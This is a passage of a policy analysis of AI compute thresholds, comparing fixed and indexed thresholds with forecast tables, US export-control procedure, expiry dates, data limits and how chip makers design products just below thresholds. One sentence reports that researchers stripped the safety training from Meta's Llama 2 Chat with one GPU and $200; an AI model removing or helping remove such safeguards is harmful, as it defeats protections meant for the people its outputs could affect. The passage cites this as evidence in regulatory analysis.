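A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, whereas an indexed threshold moves with the technology, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each kind would cover, assuming that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year, that developers spend 30% to 40% of it on training models they release, and that they divide that share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

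The table shows Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. They give running totals for the fixed thresholds, so the yearly figures here are the differences between those totals. The position of the indexed threshold is calculated separately, starting from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP they use for the largest model of 2024 and multiplying by five each year, the top of the growth range they cite, so it matches their counts only roughly.

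| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | Indexed threshold (FLOP) | New models above the indexed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 0 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 31 |
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 15 |

In 2024, the indexed threshold is lower than the EU's threshold of 10^25 and covers more models. In 2028, it covers fewer than a third as many as the EU's. The forecasts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% range is 103 to 306 for all models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 7 to 35 for models above the indexed threshold in that year. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within their method's ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from those years. Their database also leaves out many smaller models, so the medians are probably too low.

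A threshold indexed to the largest model makes each company's duties depend on how much compute its competitors use. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, and that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which the old threshold would have covered, is now exempt even though it is no safer. The regulator must also know how much compute the largest model used, which companies seldom publish.

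Lawmakers have so far preferred to set a fixed threshold and let officials change it. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the act's thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Heim and Koessler argue that the act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models, implies a threshold that rises with the frontier. They also want regulators to keep the power to adjust an indexed threshold, because a formula cannot account for new evidence about danger.

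The 1990s computer limits are the best test of this choice. Presidents could raise the license limit at once, and it stayed above the speed of desktop processors. The 1998 act's waiting period delayed increases to the notice limit, which came to cover Apple's Power Mac G4.

Raising a threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it does not limit what governments require of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the 10^26 threshold is supposed to rise to cover only a few systems. He then outlines later steps beyond notification, with data center audits, inspections and government approval of training runs. He expects the first structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Belfield, a co-author of the paper with the five guardrails, welcomes this, but it is close to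 what critics predict.

### Expiry dates and compulsory review

An expiry date is meant to make officials justify a rule again or lose it, but they can sometimes get around it. The Export Administration Act of 1979, then the main US export control law, had an expiry date. When it lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force from 2001 until Congress replaced the law in 2018. The repeal, reprinted in *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a compilation of sanctions and export laws, describes the old act as "continued in effect" under those powers. Expiry dates set by an agency are weaker still because the agency can move them, as BIS did with the date on which its suspended Affiliates Rule returns.

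A compulsory review makes officials look at a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. Sastry and colleagues suggest modeling yearly reviews of compute thresholds on the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose officials must review their list at least every two years. Heim and Koessler propose that officials check the thresholds every few months. How often officials look may matter less than whose figures they use, as with the sales forecasts behind the 190,000 MTOPS limit.

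### Written exclusions and limits on data

A legislature can state in the law what an agency may not regulate. The 1994 wiretap act's exclusion of electronic messaging held, but an exclusion of internet providers that appeared only in a committee report did not. An exclusion's strength also depends on its wording. The 2026 chip-security text excludes gaming cards outright, but it only avoids directing the Commerce Secretary to require kill switches, rather than prohibiting such a requirement. A later legislature can repeal any exclusion.

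Limits on data use prevent an agency from collecting information for one purpose and using it for another. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department share export licensing and enforcement information, case by case, with agencies that have no role in enforcing export controls. Reports about a data center's customers could therefore reach officials with other aims. Congress could require Commerce to use such data only for export enforcement and to delete it after a set time.

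Limiting the data regulators collect is safer than relying on their promise not to look at it. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. The drawback is a high rate of false alarms, since a chip forecasting the weather would also answer late, and the auditor would need another way to clear its owner.

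### How export law skips the usual procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect (5 U.S.C. 553). It also lets courts strike down arbitrary rules (5 U.S.C. 701–706). The 2018 export control statute exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) work under that statute from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5 (50 U.S.C. 4821). BIS therefore has no duty under these provisions to propose a rule, take comments or defend its reasoning in court, though companies facing civil penalties still get a formal hearing.

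The 1979 act contained the same exemption but softened it. In the section reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress declared its intent that, where practicable, officials publish export controls as proposals with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment" before they took effect. Section 4821 has no such declaration. It requires the President to notify one Senate and one House committee in advance of any change to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but it gives the committees no power to stop the change. Commerce must also report to Congress each year on the effects of the controls. The report must cover topics such as licensing times and help for small businesses, but it need not address whether a threshold has become outdated.

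The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can choose to issue an interim final rule without the justification other agencies must give, and the statute sets no deadline for answering comments or issuing a final version. Its October 2023 chip rule was an interim rule that amended the interim rule of 2022. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was also an interim rule, as is the latest, the remote-access rule of 2026. Comments can still change a rule, as they did in 2023, when BIS narrowed its control on products containing advanced chips.

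BIS's reason for acting without warning is that Chinese buyers would otherwise stockpile chips. That is a good argument for a ban that starts at once, but a poor one for the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect immediately, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), but its grace period gave buyers four months to stockpile anyway. BIS could have used those months to consider comments on a proposal.

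The exemption helps BIS loosen controls as quickly as it tightens them. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China was a final rule, with conditions such as third-party testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). People who thought those sales dangerous had no right to a hearing, just as Nvidia had none a year earlier.

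Congress could limit the exemption and still let BIS act without advance warning. An interim rule could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 18 months unless BIS answers the comments and issues a final rule. But BIS might miss the deadline, which would reopen sales it meant to stop.

### The case against narrow rules

Manufacturers design products to fall just below precise thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H800, the RTX 4090D and the H20. A broad rule that officials can interpret freely is harder to design around, which is a reason to keep some vagueness.

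One compromise is to apply lighter requirements in a band below the threshold. The 2023 chip rule's notification requirement, which Mondaq calls a "gray zone", lets BIS see new designs early without banning them. But Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the band's lower limit.

Rising thresholds have a more serious flaw. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, by a factor of about three each year according to the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty on superintelligence. Researchers use the term effective compute for training compute adjusted for such improvements. From 2024 to 2028 the indexed threshold in the table rises by a factor of 5^4 = 625. Over the same four years algorithms improve by a factor of 3^4 = 81. The effective compute of a model just under the threshold therefore grows by

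625 × 81 ≈ 50,000

With a fixed threshold, it would grow only 81-fold. In 2026, the indexed rule would stop covering models trained with as much compute as GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although by then such models could be far more capable than GPT-4 was.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. If the worry is that new models have abilities nobody has prepared for, regulators should watch the largest models, which a rising threshold lets them do. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. But a falling threshold would cover start-ups and universities, a dilemma that Heim and Koessler recognize.

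Any compute threshold high enough to spare small developers will miss some dangers. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, with less than 10^23 operations. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues, who advise governments to regulate only large-scale AI chips, acknowledge that this would leave risky abilities increasingly within reach of "ungovernable" compute. They write that society must use the most powerful systems to prepare defenses in time.

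Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would decide whether heavier duties apply. The EU's approach is similar, in that a developer above 10^25 FLOP can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users. This can help catch dangerous models that the threshold misses, but developers below the threshold can no longer be sure of avoiding the heavier duties. Testing is also unreliable and expensive, so the threshold still has to be high enough that the companies above it can pay for the tests.

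Flexible wording does less harm in a rule's duties than in its definition of who must perform them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles for frontier developers, such as requiring safe systems, and add specific rules as they learn. This approach assumes that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty. Small firms with no lawyers cannot, so the rules should define exactly who is covered.

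### Which limits the record supports

The table ranks the limits by how well past cases support them, from strongest to weakest.

| Limit | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A statute excludes a service or product by name | Wiretap duties never reached messaging apps | Legislatures can repeal it |
| 2. Officials can raise a threshold quickly | The 1990s license limit stayed above desktop computers | Officials trusted industry forecasts |
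| 3. The definition covers one market | The Munitions List covered only military body armor but all encryption | The RTX 4090 exceeds BIS's ceiling |
| 4. The system collects little data | Banknote detectors kept their purpose; printer dots did not | Few cases |
| 5. A rule requires two conditions | State laws spare small developers so far | BIS dropped a condition after a year |
| 6. The agency must take comments and face courts | The FCC's 2025 ruling skipped comments and lasted ten months | The FCC took comments in 2005 and still widened the wiretap rules |
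| 7. The rule expires or officials must review it | Little | Presidents continued the 1979 act after it lapsed |
| 8. The threshold is indexed | Forecasts only | No government has tried it on AI models |

Limits 1 to 3 rank highest because the evidence for each comes from a single set of rules in which the part with the limit stayed narrow and the part without it spread. Public comment ranks lower because it seems to make rules more durable, whether they are broad or narrow.

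The second limit works only if officials want to use it. BIS could raise its 4,800 TPP threshold at any time but has chosen not to, so gaming cards will continue to exceed it, even if the AI OVERWATCH Act passes.
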